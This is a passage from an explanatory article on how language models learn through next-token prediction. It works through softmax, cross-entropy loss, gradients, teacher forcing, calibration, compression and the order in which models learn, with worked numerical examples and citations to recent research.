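# How language models learn by predicting the next token, and how training data shapes what they learn

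## What is a language model, and what is it trained to do?

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that could come next. The large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are neural networks, which make predictions by doing many steps of simple arithmetic with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set the parameters by having the model predict real text, piece by piece, and adjusting the numbers slightly after each batch to improve its predictions. A large recent model makes trillions of these predictions during training. The model first learns language and facts from this text, so the amount, quality and content of the text strongly affect what the model can do and where it makes mistakes.

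### Tokens and probabilities

These pieces are called tokens. A token can be a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space, and each has an ID number because a neural network can only process numbers. The full list of tokens is the model's vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and researchers still use this vocabulary in experiments, as in *Modular TTT* (2026). Some vocabularies are much larger. *In-Place Indic Tokenizer Expansion and Continual Pretraining of Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B* (2026) describes adding about 32,000 tokens to an existing model's vocabulary, for a total of 163,072, so that words in Indian languages would split into fewer tokens.

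Token counts from different models are therefore only roughly comparable. The tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) in *Motif 3* (2026) has some tokens that span several words, and it cut the model's training text into about 12.5 trillion tokens. The tokenizers its developers compared it with would have cut the same text into more than 15 trillion.

The tokens that come before the one to be predicted are the context. For any context, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, take the context "So long and thanks for" and, to keep the sums small, pretend that the vocabulary has only four words. Suppose the scores are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The conversion, known as softmax, raises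 the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

P(token *i*) = e^(score of *i*) ÷ sum of e^(score) over the whole vocabulary

This gives 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. A real model does the same for tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens at every step.

### From one token to a whole text

Next-token probabilities are enough to give a probability to a text of any length. The chain rule of probability says how, with the upright bar meaning "given":

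P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

In the textbook example, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and then, once "all" is added to the context, gives "the" a probability of 0.77. The probability that the text continues "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Multiplying the probabilities is exact, so any error comes from the model's estimates at the individual steps. A model that gave the right probability for every next token would therefore also give the right probability for every possible document.

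The same procedure can generate text. The program picks one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the context, and has the model compute new probabilities. It repeats this until it picks a special token that marks the end of the text. Answering a question can work the same way. If the context contains the question "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" followed by a cue for an answer, "Charles" should be a probable next token, and "Darwin" should be probable once "Charles" has been added.

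Choosing each token at random according to its probability works badly, because a large vocabulary contains many odd continuations that are each very improbable but together common enough to spoil a sentence now and then. Always taking the most probable token avoids this but produces generic and repetitive text. The usual compromise is to divide the scores by a number called the temperature before the softmax. In the four-word example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, while a temperature of 10 brings all four words close to 0.25.

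### Training on the next token

Take the words "So long and thanks for all", and assume that each is one token. The training program lines them up against themselves, shifted by one place:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | So | long | and | thanks | for |
| Target | long | and | thanks | for | all |

At position 1 the context is "So", and the right answer is "long". At position 5 the context is all five input words, and the right answer is "all". A passage of L + 1 tokens gives L predictions, as the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka explains, so these six tokens give five. Real passages are longer. For example, the runs in *Modular TTT* joined documents end to end and cut the result into sequences of 2,048 or 4,096 tokens. After each batch of sequences, the program calculates the probability the model assigned to the true tokens and adjusts the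 parameters to raise it.

During training, the context is always the real text. If the model puts most of its probability on "farewell" after "So long and", it is penalized, but the context for the next prediction still ends in "So long and thanks".

Training a model to predict the next word requires no human labels, because the next word in the passage is already the right answer. Researchers call this self-supervised learning. In supervised learning, people add the answers by hand, for instance by marking thousands of film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. BERT, a Google model from 2018, also gets its answers from the text itself, but it predicts hidden words using the words on both sides, which makes it useful for classifying text but poorly suited to writing it. Self-supervision makes large-scale training practical because developers can use any text they can collect without paying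 people to label it.

Most large language models use a type of neural network called a transformer, introduced in 2017. When the network makes a prediction at one position in a sequence, it can use information from every earlier position, but a restriction called the causal mask blocks all later ones. Without the mask, the network could copy the answer instead of learning to predict it, because the token it should predict at position 3 is the input at position 4. The mask also lets the computer process all positions of a passage at once during training. Generating text is slower because each new token depends on the one before it.

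### From a guessing game to GPT

The idea of measuring knowledge of a language by prediction predates modern language models. In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, reported experiments in which a person guessed an unfamiliar passage letter by letter, learning the correct letter after each mistake. In one trial the guesser got 89 of 129 characters right, or 69%, counting spaces. The mistakes came mostly at the beginnings of words and syllables, where more continuations were possible. First guesses improved with more context, from 47% correct with three preceding letters to 60% with fourteen and 80% with a hundred.

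Shannon also showed that good guessing reduces how much text has to be sent. An exact double of the guesser could rebuild the whole passage from the correct letter wherever the guesser was wrong and a dash wherever the guesser was right, because the double would make the same guesses. From the guesses, Shannon estimated that a letter of English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information when the hundred letters before it are known, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. A character picked at random from the alphabet and the space would carry nearly 4.8 bits. Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2019), in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment*, objected that Shannon had relied on a single subject, and recruited guessers through an online marketplace instead. The exact figure matters less here than the gap between it and 4.8 bits, which is wide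 even at Shannon's upper bound.

For decades, computers predicted text mainly by counting. An n-gram model is a table of how often each run of *n* words occurs in a corpus, the body of text it learns from. A trigram model, with *n* = 3, looks up the last two words and gives each possible next word a probability based on how often it followed them. Each term in the chain rule then depends on only the last two words instead of the full context.

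Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003), in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, described two problems with this. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-word sequences, so almost any long sequence in a new text will be missing from the table, and the model has to fall back on shorter ones. The table also treats "cat" and "dog" as unrelated symbols. They instead represented each word in a vocabulary of about 17,000 as a list of 30 to 100 numbers, which a neural network learned while it learned to predict the next word. Words used in similar ways should end up with similar lists. Training on "The cat is walking in the bedroom" then also raises the probability of "A dog was running in a room", even if that sentence isn't in the corpus. On two corpora the network predicted text markedly better than the best n-gram models of the time, and averaging its predictions with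 those of a trigram model improved them further.

OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018, was the first to combine a modern transformer with self-supervised pretraining, according to the survey *Pre-Trained Models* (2021). It had 117 million parameters. Its developers first trained it to predict the next token on a large unlabelled corpus, then trained it more briefly on labelled examples of a particular task, according to *A Survey on Artificial Intelligence for Source Code* (2022). GPT-2 and GPT-3 kept the prediction task but had more parameters and more training text. *Why Do Neural Language Models Still Need Commonsense Knowledge* (2022) reports that GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion, and that the training text grew from 4 gigabytes for the first model to 40 for GPT-2 and 570 for GPT-3. GPT-3 could attempt many tasks from a written instruction or a few examples in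 its context, with no extra training for each.

### The stages of training today

Most of the text comes from the web. Many corpora begin with the archives of Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies a large sample of public web pages roughly every month. Its October 2026 archive holds 2.16 billion pages, or 371 tebibytes of uncompressed content. Developers discard much of this material and add books, code, academic papers and encyclopedias. Jurafsky and Martin describe Dolma, an open corpus of this kind that contains three trillion tokens.

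Training on that corpus is the first and longest stage, called pretraining, and there are usually two more. The Olmo 3 models are a convenient example because the Allen Institute for AI published the text and code for every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then midtraining on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, then training on another 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on the model's size, to get the model used to long documents. Post-training came last. For the version that reasons before answering, it used worked examples, then pairs of better and worse answers, then rewards for good answers, many of them to problems with a checkable solution. The larger reasoning model took roughly 56 days to produce, and the stages before post-training took about 47 of them.

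Before post-training, a language model is called a base model, and it continues text but does little else reliably. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a text whose writer says they will now write a Python function to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit. The natural continuation is the function. If the text is instead a polite request for the function, a base model may well produce nothing useful, because requests on the web are often followed by something other than what was asked for. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Its first step usually also trains the model to predict the next token, but on a much smaller set of instructions paired with good responses.

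Midtraining is the newest and most loosely defined of the three terms. *OctoThinker* (2025) cites a report that the term first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) finds no standard definition and uses the term for any phase between the other two, normally shorter than pretraining and longer than the fine-tuning that follows. *ReMiT* (2026) adds two common signs: a switch from general web text to a more selective mixture rich in code, science and reasoning, and a rapid fall in the size of each parameter adjustment. The amount of midtraining data varies a lot. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports a run of 500 billion tokens, five times the Olmo figure. After identical fine-tuning, the model with that run scored 7 percentage points higher than the model without it on SWE-bench Multilingual,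 a test of fixing real software problems.

One of the two main ways developers judge progress is validation loss. They keep some text out of training and measure how improbable its tokens are, on average, according to the model's predictions. A lower loss is better. They use held-out text because a model could otherwise score well by memorising it. Losses are only comparable between models that share a tokenizer, because the average depends on how the text is split into tokens.

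The other is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known answers. The widely used MMLU has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 areas, from law to medicine. Benchmarks come closer to measuring what people want from a model, but public ones are on the web, where the training text also comes from. If the training corpus includes the questions, the score overstates what the model can do. Outsiders can check for this when developers publish the corpus, as the Olmo team did, but for most commercial models they have to rely on what the developer reports.

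## How does a single prediction change the model?

After each batch, the computer works out whether to raise or lower each parameter, and by how much, to make the true tokens more probable. With a vocabulary of four tokens, the arithmetic is short enough to follow by hand.

### One step with four tokens

Suppose the model gives the tokens A, B, C and D the scores 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the next token in the text is B. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities of 0.644, 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032, so the right token got less than one chance in four. The loss for this prediction is the negative natural logarithm of that probability:

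loss = −ln P(right token) = −ln 0.237 = 1.44

The loss would be zero if B had a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Sebastian Raschka gives the examples of 0.693 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.605 for a probability of 0.01. The average over all the predictions in a batch is the cross-entropy loss. Its unit is the nat, which is like the bit but uses natural logarithms; one bit is about 0.69 nats. By the chain rule, the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens, and logarithms turn that product into a sum. The total loss on a passage is therefore −ln of its probability, so lowering the loss makes the passage more probable.

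Next, the computer needs to know how the loss would respond to a small change in each score. The list of these responses is the gradient. Substituting the softmax formula into the loss gives

loss = ln(e^(score of A) + e^(score of B) + e^(score of C) + e^(score of D)) − score of right token

Raising any score by a tiny amount raises the first term by that amount times the token's probability. Raising the right token's score also lowers the loss by the full amount, through the second term. So for every token:

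gradient = predicted probability − target

where the target is 1 for the right token and 0 for the others. To lower the loss, the computer subtracts the gradient, multiplied by a step size, from the scores. With a step size of 1, the example works out like this:

| Token | Score | Probability | Target | Gradient | New score | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.644 | 0 | 0.644 | 1.356 | 0.353 |
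| B (right) | 1 | 0.237 | 1 | −0.763 | 1.763 | 0.531 |
| C | 0 | 0.087 | 0 | 0.087 | −0.087 | 0.083 |
| D | −1 | 0.032 | 0 | 0.032 | −1.032 | 0.032 |

The probability of B, the right token, rises from 0.237 to 0.531, and the loss falls from 1.44 to 0.63. Nearly all the decrease in probability comes from A, the wrong token with the highest probability, while D hardly changes. The loss contains only the probability of the right token. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Diversity or Precision?* that the others go down because softmax makes all the probabilities add up to 1.

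The gradient also shrinks as predictions improve. If B had had a probability of 0.99, its gradient would have been only −0.01, so tokens that the model predicts well contribute little to training. The target for C is 0 even if C would have been a good continuation, such as a synonym of B. Only passages in which C comes next can push its score back up.

### From scores to parameters

The model calculates the scores afresh for each context from its parameters, so the computer can change them only by adjusting the parameters. To find the gradient for each parameter, it works backward from the scores, using a method called backpropagation. Suppose part of B's score comes from multiplying a parameter *w* = 0.5 by a number *h* = 2 from the layer before. A small increase in *w* raises the score by twice as much, so the gradient for *w* is −0.763 × 2, or about −1.53. A small increase in *h* raises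 the score by half as much, which contributes −0.763 × 0.5, or about −0.38, to the gradient for *h*. But *h* is itself calculated from earlier parameters, so the computer repeats the process one layer back, and continues until it reaches the lists of numbers that represent the input tokens. A single backward pass gives the gradient for every parameter in the model.

The update then has the same form as before:

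new parameter = old parameter − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number, because the gradient describes the loss accurately only near the current parameters. In practice, developers use refinements of this rule. Manning's *Pretraining on Unlabeled Data*, a chapter of a programming textbook, uses AdamW, a common refinement that smooths the gradient over recent steps, scales the step separately for each parameter, and pulls the parameters slightly towards zero.

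One token has very little influence on an update because the gradient is averaged over every prediction in the batch, and a single sequence of 2,048 tokens contributes 2,048 predictions. A batch is still a tiny sample of the corpus, so an update can make the model slightly worse on the rest of the text. Developers accept this because each step takes little compute and the errors tend to average out over many steps.

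### Effects on other contexts

The same parameters take part in predictions for every context, so an update made for one sentence also changes the probabilities for others. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis, breaks this side effect into three factors. After one small step on a training example, the change in the model's log-probabilities for some other input is approximately

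−learning rate × *A* × *K* × *G*

*G* is the gap between prediction and target on the training example, as in the table. *K* measures how similarly the model treats the two inputs, meaning how much the same parameter changes move the scores for both. *A* adjusts the result to account for the probabilities the model already gives for the second input.

Ren demonstrated this with a network that classifies images of handwritten digits, using an unusually large learning rate to make the effect visible. After one step on an image of a 4, the network gave that image a higher probability of being a 4. It also gave an image of a 9 a higher probability of being a 4, because the two shapes are similar. Its prediction for an image of a 0 barely changed.

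Generalisation can begin with this spillover. In the example from Bengio and colleagues, it could let training on the sentence about a cat in the bedroom raise the probability of the one about a dog in a room. The digit experiment shows that the spillover can also be wrong, since the 9 was not a 4. The model has to learn from further examples which similarities matter.

In another experiment, Ren trained a small network on artificial data from three overlapping groups and tracked its predictions for individual examples. When an example's label disagreed with those of similar examples, the prediction first moved towards the similar examples' label and only later towards the example's own. Early in training, the similar examples all have large gaps, so their combined gradients outweigh the odd example's. Once the network predicts them well, their gradients shrink and the odd example's gradient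 dominates. The same update rule can therefore make a network learn a general pattern first and memorise the exception later. These experiments used small classifiers, but Ren shows that the three-factor formula also holds for language models if the effects of all the tokens in the training text are added together.

### Training all positions at once

Always using the real text as context during training is called teacher forcing. *Professor Forcing* (2016) traces it to work by Williams and Zipser in 1989. *Soft Teacher Forcing* (Fahes, Schmid and Arnab, 2026) describes it as the implicit standard for transformer language models.

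Teacher forcing makes parallel training possible. The input at position 500 is already known, so the computer doesn't have to wait for the prediction at position 499. Because the causal mask hides later tokens from each position, one forward pass can produce the predictions for every position, and one backward pass can compute the gradients for all of them.

Training the positions together also affects what the model computes at each of them. At position 5, the network produces a list of numbers, called a representation, which it uses to predict token 6. Later positions use this representation too, so when the model predicts token 20 badly, part of the gradient flows back to position 5. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) points out that a token's representation receives gradients from all the tokens that follow it. Training can therefore favour calculations that only become useful much later,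 even though the task is to predict one token ahead.

The drawback of teacher forcing is that a model writing its own text has to continue from its own mistakes, which it never had to do in training. *Professor Forcing* studied recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time, and found that their internal states during free writing drifted away from those during teacher forcing. Teacher forcing can also let a model rely on shortcuts when the true earlier tokens reveal most of the answer.

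An older remedy, scheduled sampling, replaces some of the true earlier tokens with the model's own predictions. The target is still the next token of the original text, which may no longer fit the altered context. Scheduled sampling helped in experiments, but *Professor Forcing* cites a 2015 theoretical objection that it may fail to converge on the correct model even with unlimited data. Fahes and colleagues tried a gentler version in fine-tuning. They ran the true text through the model once, blended the numerical representation of each true token with those of the tokens the model had predicted in its place, and trained the model on the blend. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma model then solved 49.3% of the problems in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, compared with 44.7% after ordinary teacher forcing and 46.4% after scheduled sampling. Feeding the predictions back through the model many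 times made the results worse. So training a model partly on its own predictions can help, at least in fine-tuning, but the best results came from staying close to the true text.

### The lowest possible loss

Each update pushes the model towards one particular token. Over a whole corpus, though, the same context can have different continuations, and the pushes conflict. Suppose that "The capital of France is" occurs many times, followed by "Paris" nine times in ten and by "Lyon" once in ten. The average loss then depends on how the model divides its probability between the two:

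| Probability of "Paris" | Probability of "Lyon" | Average loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.362 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.325 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.470 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.692 |

The average loss is lowest when the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and "Lyon" 0.1, which are their frequencies in the text. A model that is 99.9% sure of "Paris" has about the same average loss as one that gives the two cities equal chances, because its loss is so large when "Lyon" does appear. The gradient gives the same result. When "Paris" has a probability of 0.9, each occurrence of "Paris" pushes its score up by 0.1 and each occurrence of "Lyon" pushes it down by 0.9. Nine occurrences of "Paris" cancel one of "Lyon", so on average the score doesn't change.

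This holds for any number of tokens. Let *q*(*x*) be how often token *x* follows a context in the text, as a fraction, and let *p*(*x*) be the model's probability for it. The expected loss splits into two parts:

−Σ *q*(*x*) ln *p*(*x*) = −Σ *q*(*x*) ln *q*(*x*) + Σ *q*(*x*) ln [*q*(*x*) ÷ *p*(*x*)]

The first term on the right is the entropy of the text, a measure of how unpredictable the next token is. It doesn't depend on the model, so training can't reduce it. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss that comes from using the model's probabilities instead of the true frequencies.

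The divergence can't be negative. For any positive number *u*, ln *u* is at most *u* − 1, with equality only when *u* = 1. Setting *u* = *p*(*x*) ÷ *q*(*x*) gives

Σ *q*(*x*) ln [*p*(*x*) ÷ *q*(*x*)] ≤ Σ *q*(*x*) [*p*(*x*) ÷ *q*(*x*) − 1] = Σ *p*(*x*) − Σ *q*(*x*) ≤ 0

where the sums cover the tokens that do occur in that context. The left-hand side is the divergence with its sign reversed, so the divergence is at least zero, and it is exactly zero only when *p* equals *q* everywhere. Gonzàlez i Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, state the same identity for whole sequences: lowering the loss drives the model's distribution towards that of the training data, as far as the model's capacity allows.

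Giving too little probability to a token that does occur can raise the loss much more than giving a little to tokens that don't. A model that puts 1% of its probability on nonsense, and is otherwise right, adds about 0.01 nats per token to its loss. One that gives "Lyon" a 0.1% chance instead of the correct 10% adds an average of 0.37. Training therefore pushes hard against leaving out anything that occurs in the text and only weakly against spreading a little probability over things that don't. This helps explain why pure random sampling from a model occasionally produces an absurd word.

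Most long contexts occur only once in a corpus, so their single continuation has a frequency of 100%. A model that had memorized the training text would therefore have the lowest loss on it. The Manning chapter gives a small example, a GPT-style model trained repeatedly on about 5,000 tokens. After the second pass, the training loss kept falling while the validation loss levelled off, and the model often reproduced passages word for word. A model with too few parameters to memorize its corpus has to combine evidence from similar contexts through shared parameters. Its predictions more often approach the frequencies for a kind of context, such as statements about capital cities, than those for one exact string.

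### Perplexity and compression

Researchers often report the loss as perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss in nats. In the four-token example, a loss of 1.44 gives a perplexity of 4.2, the same as choosing among 4.2 equally likely tokens. The best possible model of the "Paris" and "Lyon" context has a perplexity of 1.38. A model that spread its probability evenly over GPT-2's vocabulary would have a loss of 10.8 and a perplexity of 50,257, roughly where an untrained model starts. Because perplexity is exponential in the loss, lowering the loss by 0.1 lowers perplexity by about 10%, whatever the starting loss.

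The loss also measures how far the model could compress a text. Shannon argued that a double of the guesser could rebuild a passage from the guesser's mistakes. Arithmetic coding is a modern counterpart, which *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains with the string "AIXI". The encoder divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible first letters in proportion to their probabilities. "A" has a probability of 0.45 and gets the part from 0 to 0.45, which the encoder then divides among the possible second letters in the same way. "I" has a probability of 0.6 after "A", so "AI" gets a part 0.27 wide, from 0.09 to 0.36. After the last letter, the encoder writes down a binary fraction inside the remaining interval, in this case with seven digits. A receiver with the same model can repeat the divisions and recover the text.

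The width of the final interval is the probability *P* of the whole text, and picking out that interval takes about −log₂ *P* bits. The encoded message is therefore as long as the model's total loss on the text, measured in bits, plus at most a couple of bits of overhead, so training a model to predict text is the same task as training it to compress text. In the four-token example, the right token takes 2.08 bits before the update and 0.91 after it.

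Delétang and colleagues tested this on the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of the English Wikipedia. Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, compressed the text to 8.9% of its original size. The common compression program gzip compressed it to 32.3%, or 48.1% when it had to work in the same short chunks as the model. Llama 2's result is about 0.7 bits per byte, near the bottom of Shannon's range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter, although a web archive full of formatting codes isn't quite comparable with the prose he studied. The 8.9% also leaves out the model itself, which takes up 14 gigabytes, so including it would make the compressed file about fourteen times as large as the original text.

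A model also compresses text into fewer bits when the text is closer to its training data. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) found in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that a small set of extra parameters, trained on text from the same subject area, roughly halved the compressed size of text written by chatbots.

### Frequency, truth and calibration

The loss doesn't depend on whether a sentence is true. If one text in ten names Lyon as the capital of France, the model with the lowest loss gives "Lyon" a probability of 0.1, and lowering that probability to correct the mistake would raise its loss. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that large corpora contain many factual errors and that base models may replicate them. Context offers some protection, because the model can learn different continuations for an encyclopedia entry and a joke. The prompt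 then determines which of them the model continues.

Gonzàlez i Català and colleagues tested the link between certainty and correctness in sixteen openly available models on four sets of reasoning problems. When base models grew more certain of an answer while working through a problem, they did not reliably give the correct answer a higher probability. The link was generally stronger after post-training, and in a controlled experiment it emerged as the researchers fine-tuned a model on worked solutions.

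One benefit of matching frequencies is that it tends to make the model calibrated, so that predictions with a probability of 70% come true about 70% of the time. Kalai and colleagues give a simple argument for this. They consider all the outputs to which the model gives more than some threshold probability. If the combined probability of these outputs is higher than their share of the real text, scaling their probabilities down by the same factor lowers the loss, and if it is lower, scaling them up does. At a minimum of the loss, neither change can help, so the combined probability must equal the share. This result for a single threshold is weaker than full calibration, but the same reasoning applies to finer adjustments.

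Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extend the argument from single tokens to the meaning of an answer. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings but the same answer, so they sampled many responses to each question and grouped those with the same meaning. Suppose a model gives one answer to each of a set of questions a probability of 70%, but only 60% of those answers are right. Lowering the probability of those answers, in all their wordings, would reduce the loss. They prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce the loss. They assume that training finds these adjustments, which they consider plausible when the model can tell, before it starts to answer, how likely it is to give each answer.

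Their experiments fit this well. Across four sets of questions and models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. They were not when they reasoned step by step first, presumably because the answer depended on reasoning they had yet to write. Post-trained models were not reliably calibrated in any format. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a similar comparison for GPT-4. Its probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and much less so afterwards.

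A model can also be well calibrated on the next token but poorly calibrated over a long text. If a model matched human writing overall, its own text would be as unpredictable to it, on average, as human text is. Earlier research found that generated text becomes less predictable and lower in quality as it gets longer. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, 2025) measured this in models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and found that the large ones accumulated error at nearly the same rate as the small ones. This may be why people still exclude the least likely tokens when sampling from large models.

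For some purposes, developers may not want a model's probabilities to match the training data exactly. Wu and colleagues modified the cross-entropy loss to concentrate either more or less probability on the true token, and pretrained models on 500 billion tokens with each version. All versions reached similar perplexities. In their tests on mathematics, the models with sharper probabilities were the better starting point for reinforcement learning, contrary to the conventional view that flatter probabilities are better because the model tries more varied solutions.

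## What does a model learn from predicting words, and in what order?

Before training, a model gives every token roughly the same probability. The quickest way to lower its loss is to learn how common each token is, because that helps with every prediction. Further improvement has to come from the context, at first from the last word or two and later from longer stretches. Researchers can follow this progression in models whose developers saved copies, called checkpoints, throughout training.

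### From word counts to context

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They included transformers and two other designs, Mamba and RWKV, which carry a running summary of the text forward instead of looking back at every earlier token. They gave each model sentences that were not in its training text and recorded the probability it assigned to one word in each sentence. Then they tried to predict the logarithm of that probability from three simple numbers: how common the word is, how often it follows the four words before it, and how close its meaning is to those of the words in the context.

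Early in training, when word frequency mattered most, the best weighting of the three numbers explained 86% to 98% of the variance in the log-probabilities, depending on the model. As the models came to depend less on frequency and more on the preceding words, this share dropped sharply and then levelled off. After the earliest steps, it never fell below half, even in the largest models. As training went on, the models' predictions resembled those of increasingly long n-gram tables, from single words up to sequences of five. Larger models moved further away from the short n-grams than small ones did.

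Models of all three designs learned in the same order. Michaelov and colleagues trained 18 small models, giving all three designs the same text in the same order. From step 80 onwards, any two models' log-probabilities had a correlation of at least 0.93. The prediction task and the text seem to shape early learning more than the network's design does, although these models saw only about two billion tokens.

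The 98% comes from a stage when the models were still poor at predicting text, so it doesn't mean that a language model is 98% word counting. Variance also counts every word equally, so it can hide large errors on a few important ones. Suppose the log-probabilities have a variance of 9, and the three numbers predict them perfectly for 99 words in 100 but miss by 5 nats on the other one. These misses leave only 0.01 × 5² = 0.25 of the variance unexplained, less than 3% of the total. But 5 nats is a factor of about 148, enough to turn a probability of 60% into 0.4%. If the hundredth word is the answer to a question, the model's ability to answer it is entirely in the unexplained 3%. Consistent with this, in the largest transformers, the explained share fell furthest late in training, when they were already doing better than the small ones on standard benchmarks.

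Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, found that a small GPT-2 learned general patterns in how English verbs are used before it learned the details of individual verbs, although the move towards longer n-grams might suggest that models memorise particular phrases first. They took sentences with verbs like "give" or "go", cut them off after "to the", and compared the model's predictions for the next word. A person or group usually follows "give … to the", and a place usually follows "go to the". The model began to separate these two classes about 50 steps before it distinguished between verbs in the same class. For another pair of classes, verbs like "meet" and verbs like "spray", both differences appeared at the same time. Differences between individual verbs then kept growing until the end of training. In a comparison method that only counted the words found near each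 verb, verbs of the same class became less similar at first and more similar later. The GPT-2 result matches the pattern in Ren's small classifiers, which learned what similar examples had in common before they learned the exceptions.

### Copying a pattern from the context

Counts from the corpus are no help with something that appears for the first time in the text at hand. If a story introduces a Captain Orlova, the next "Captain" is quite likely to come before "Orlova", even if that name was never in the training data. Transformers learn to make such predictions with components called induction heads. An attention head is a part of a transformer layer that brings information from earlier positions to the current one, and an induction head does this in a particular way. If each word is one token, it works as follows:

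1. At the first "Orlova", a head in an early layer copies information from the position before it. The model's representation of "Orlova" now also records that the previous token was "Captain".
2. At the second "Captain", an induction head in a later layer gives most weight to the earlier position whose previous token was "Captain". That position is "Orlova".
3. The induction head copies "Orlova" to the current position, which raises its score as the next token.

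This takes at least two layers, because the match in step 2 depends on the record made in step 1. The head learns a general rule that what followed a token before may follow it again. The rule works for any pair of tokens, and the head doesn't store anything about Orlova in its parameters.

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) followed how these heads developed in a two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters and eight heads per layer. Two heads in the first layer attend to the previous token, and two in the second layer are induction heads. The mechanism had formed by training step 17,500 of 50,000. Three more models, with different starting parameters and a different order of training text, developed in much the same way. Michaelov and colleagues cite other experiments in which such heads appeared only after the model had learned the n-grams of its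 corpus. Many researchers think induction heads contribute to in-context learning, the ability that let GPT-3 pick up a task from a few examples in its context.

### Sudden drops behind a smooth curve

A model's average loss falls smoothly during training, quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, a study from June 2026, looked at the losses of individual tokens in a fixed set of held-out text. The same word in two different passages counted as two tokens. Most losses stayed roughly level, fell within a fairly short interval, and levelled off again. The researchers described each one with an S-shaped curve:

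loss at step *t* ≈ final loss + drop × [1 − σ(λ(*t* − τ))]

where σ rises from 0 to 1. The number τ is the middle of the fall, which they call the token's learning time, and λ says how abrupt the fall is. In repeated runs with different random starting points, the same token tended to have a similar learning time.

Sudden drops in the loss on individual tokens can add up to a smooth average curve if they happen at different times. Suppose the loss on each of 1,000 tokens falls by 2 nats in a single drop. If 400 tokens drop in the first thousand steps, 200 in the second thousand and 100 in the third, the average loss falls by 0.8, then 0.4, then 0.2 nats. The curve flattens because fewer tokens are left to learn in each period, even though the loss on each token falls all at once.

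To test this on real text, the researchers replaced each token's own drop in loss with a drop of the same average shape, centred on the time that token was learned. Added together, these drops closely matched the rate at which the actual average loss fell. This held in three sets of experiments: a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens, 50 runs of a smaller model on 1 to 35 billion tokens, and 60 models with up to about 6 billion parameters, each trained on only 10 billion tokens.

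The match shows that the number of tokens learned in each period matters much more than differences in how they are learned. It doesn't explain why the learning times are spread out as they are, since the researchers calculated those times from the same losses. In a controlled experiment that comes closer to identifying a cause, they trained a small transformer on arithmetic problems of ten lengths, with equal numbers of each. It learned the short problems first and the long ones last, and the average loss fell in nearly a straight line, without the long flat tail seen on ordinary text. So when the mixture of easy and hard material changed, the shape of the curve changed too.

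In the real corpus, the model learned common tokens before rare ones, and tokens it could predict from a few preceding words before those that needed hundreds. On average, it learned tokens from books, papers and general web pages first, then those from mathematics and factual text, and then those from reasoning, question answering and code. Developers can use this order to adjust the training mixture. When the researchers gave a small model more of the text it was about to learn from, and less of the rest, its validation loss fell 11% faster than with the original mixture.

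### The order of skills

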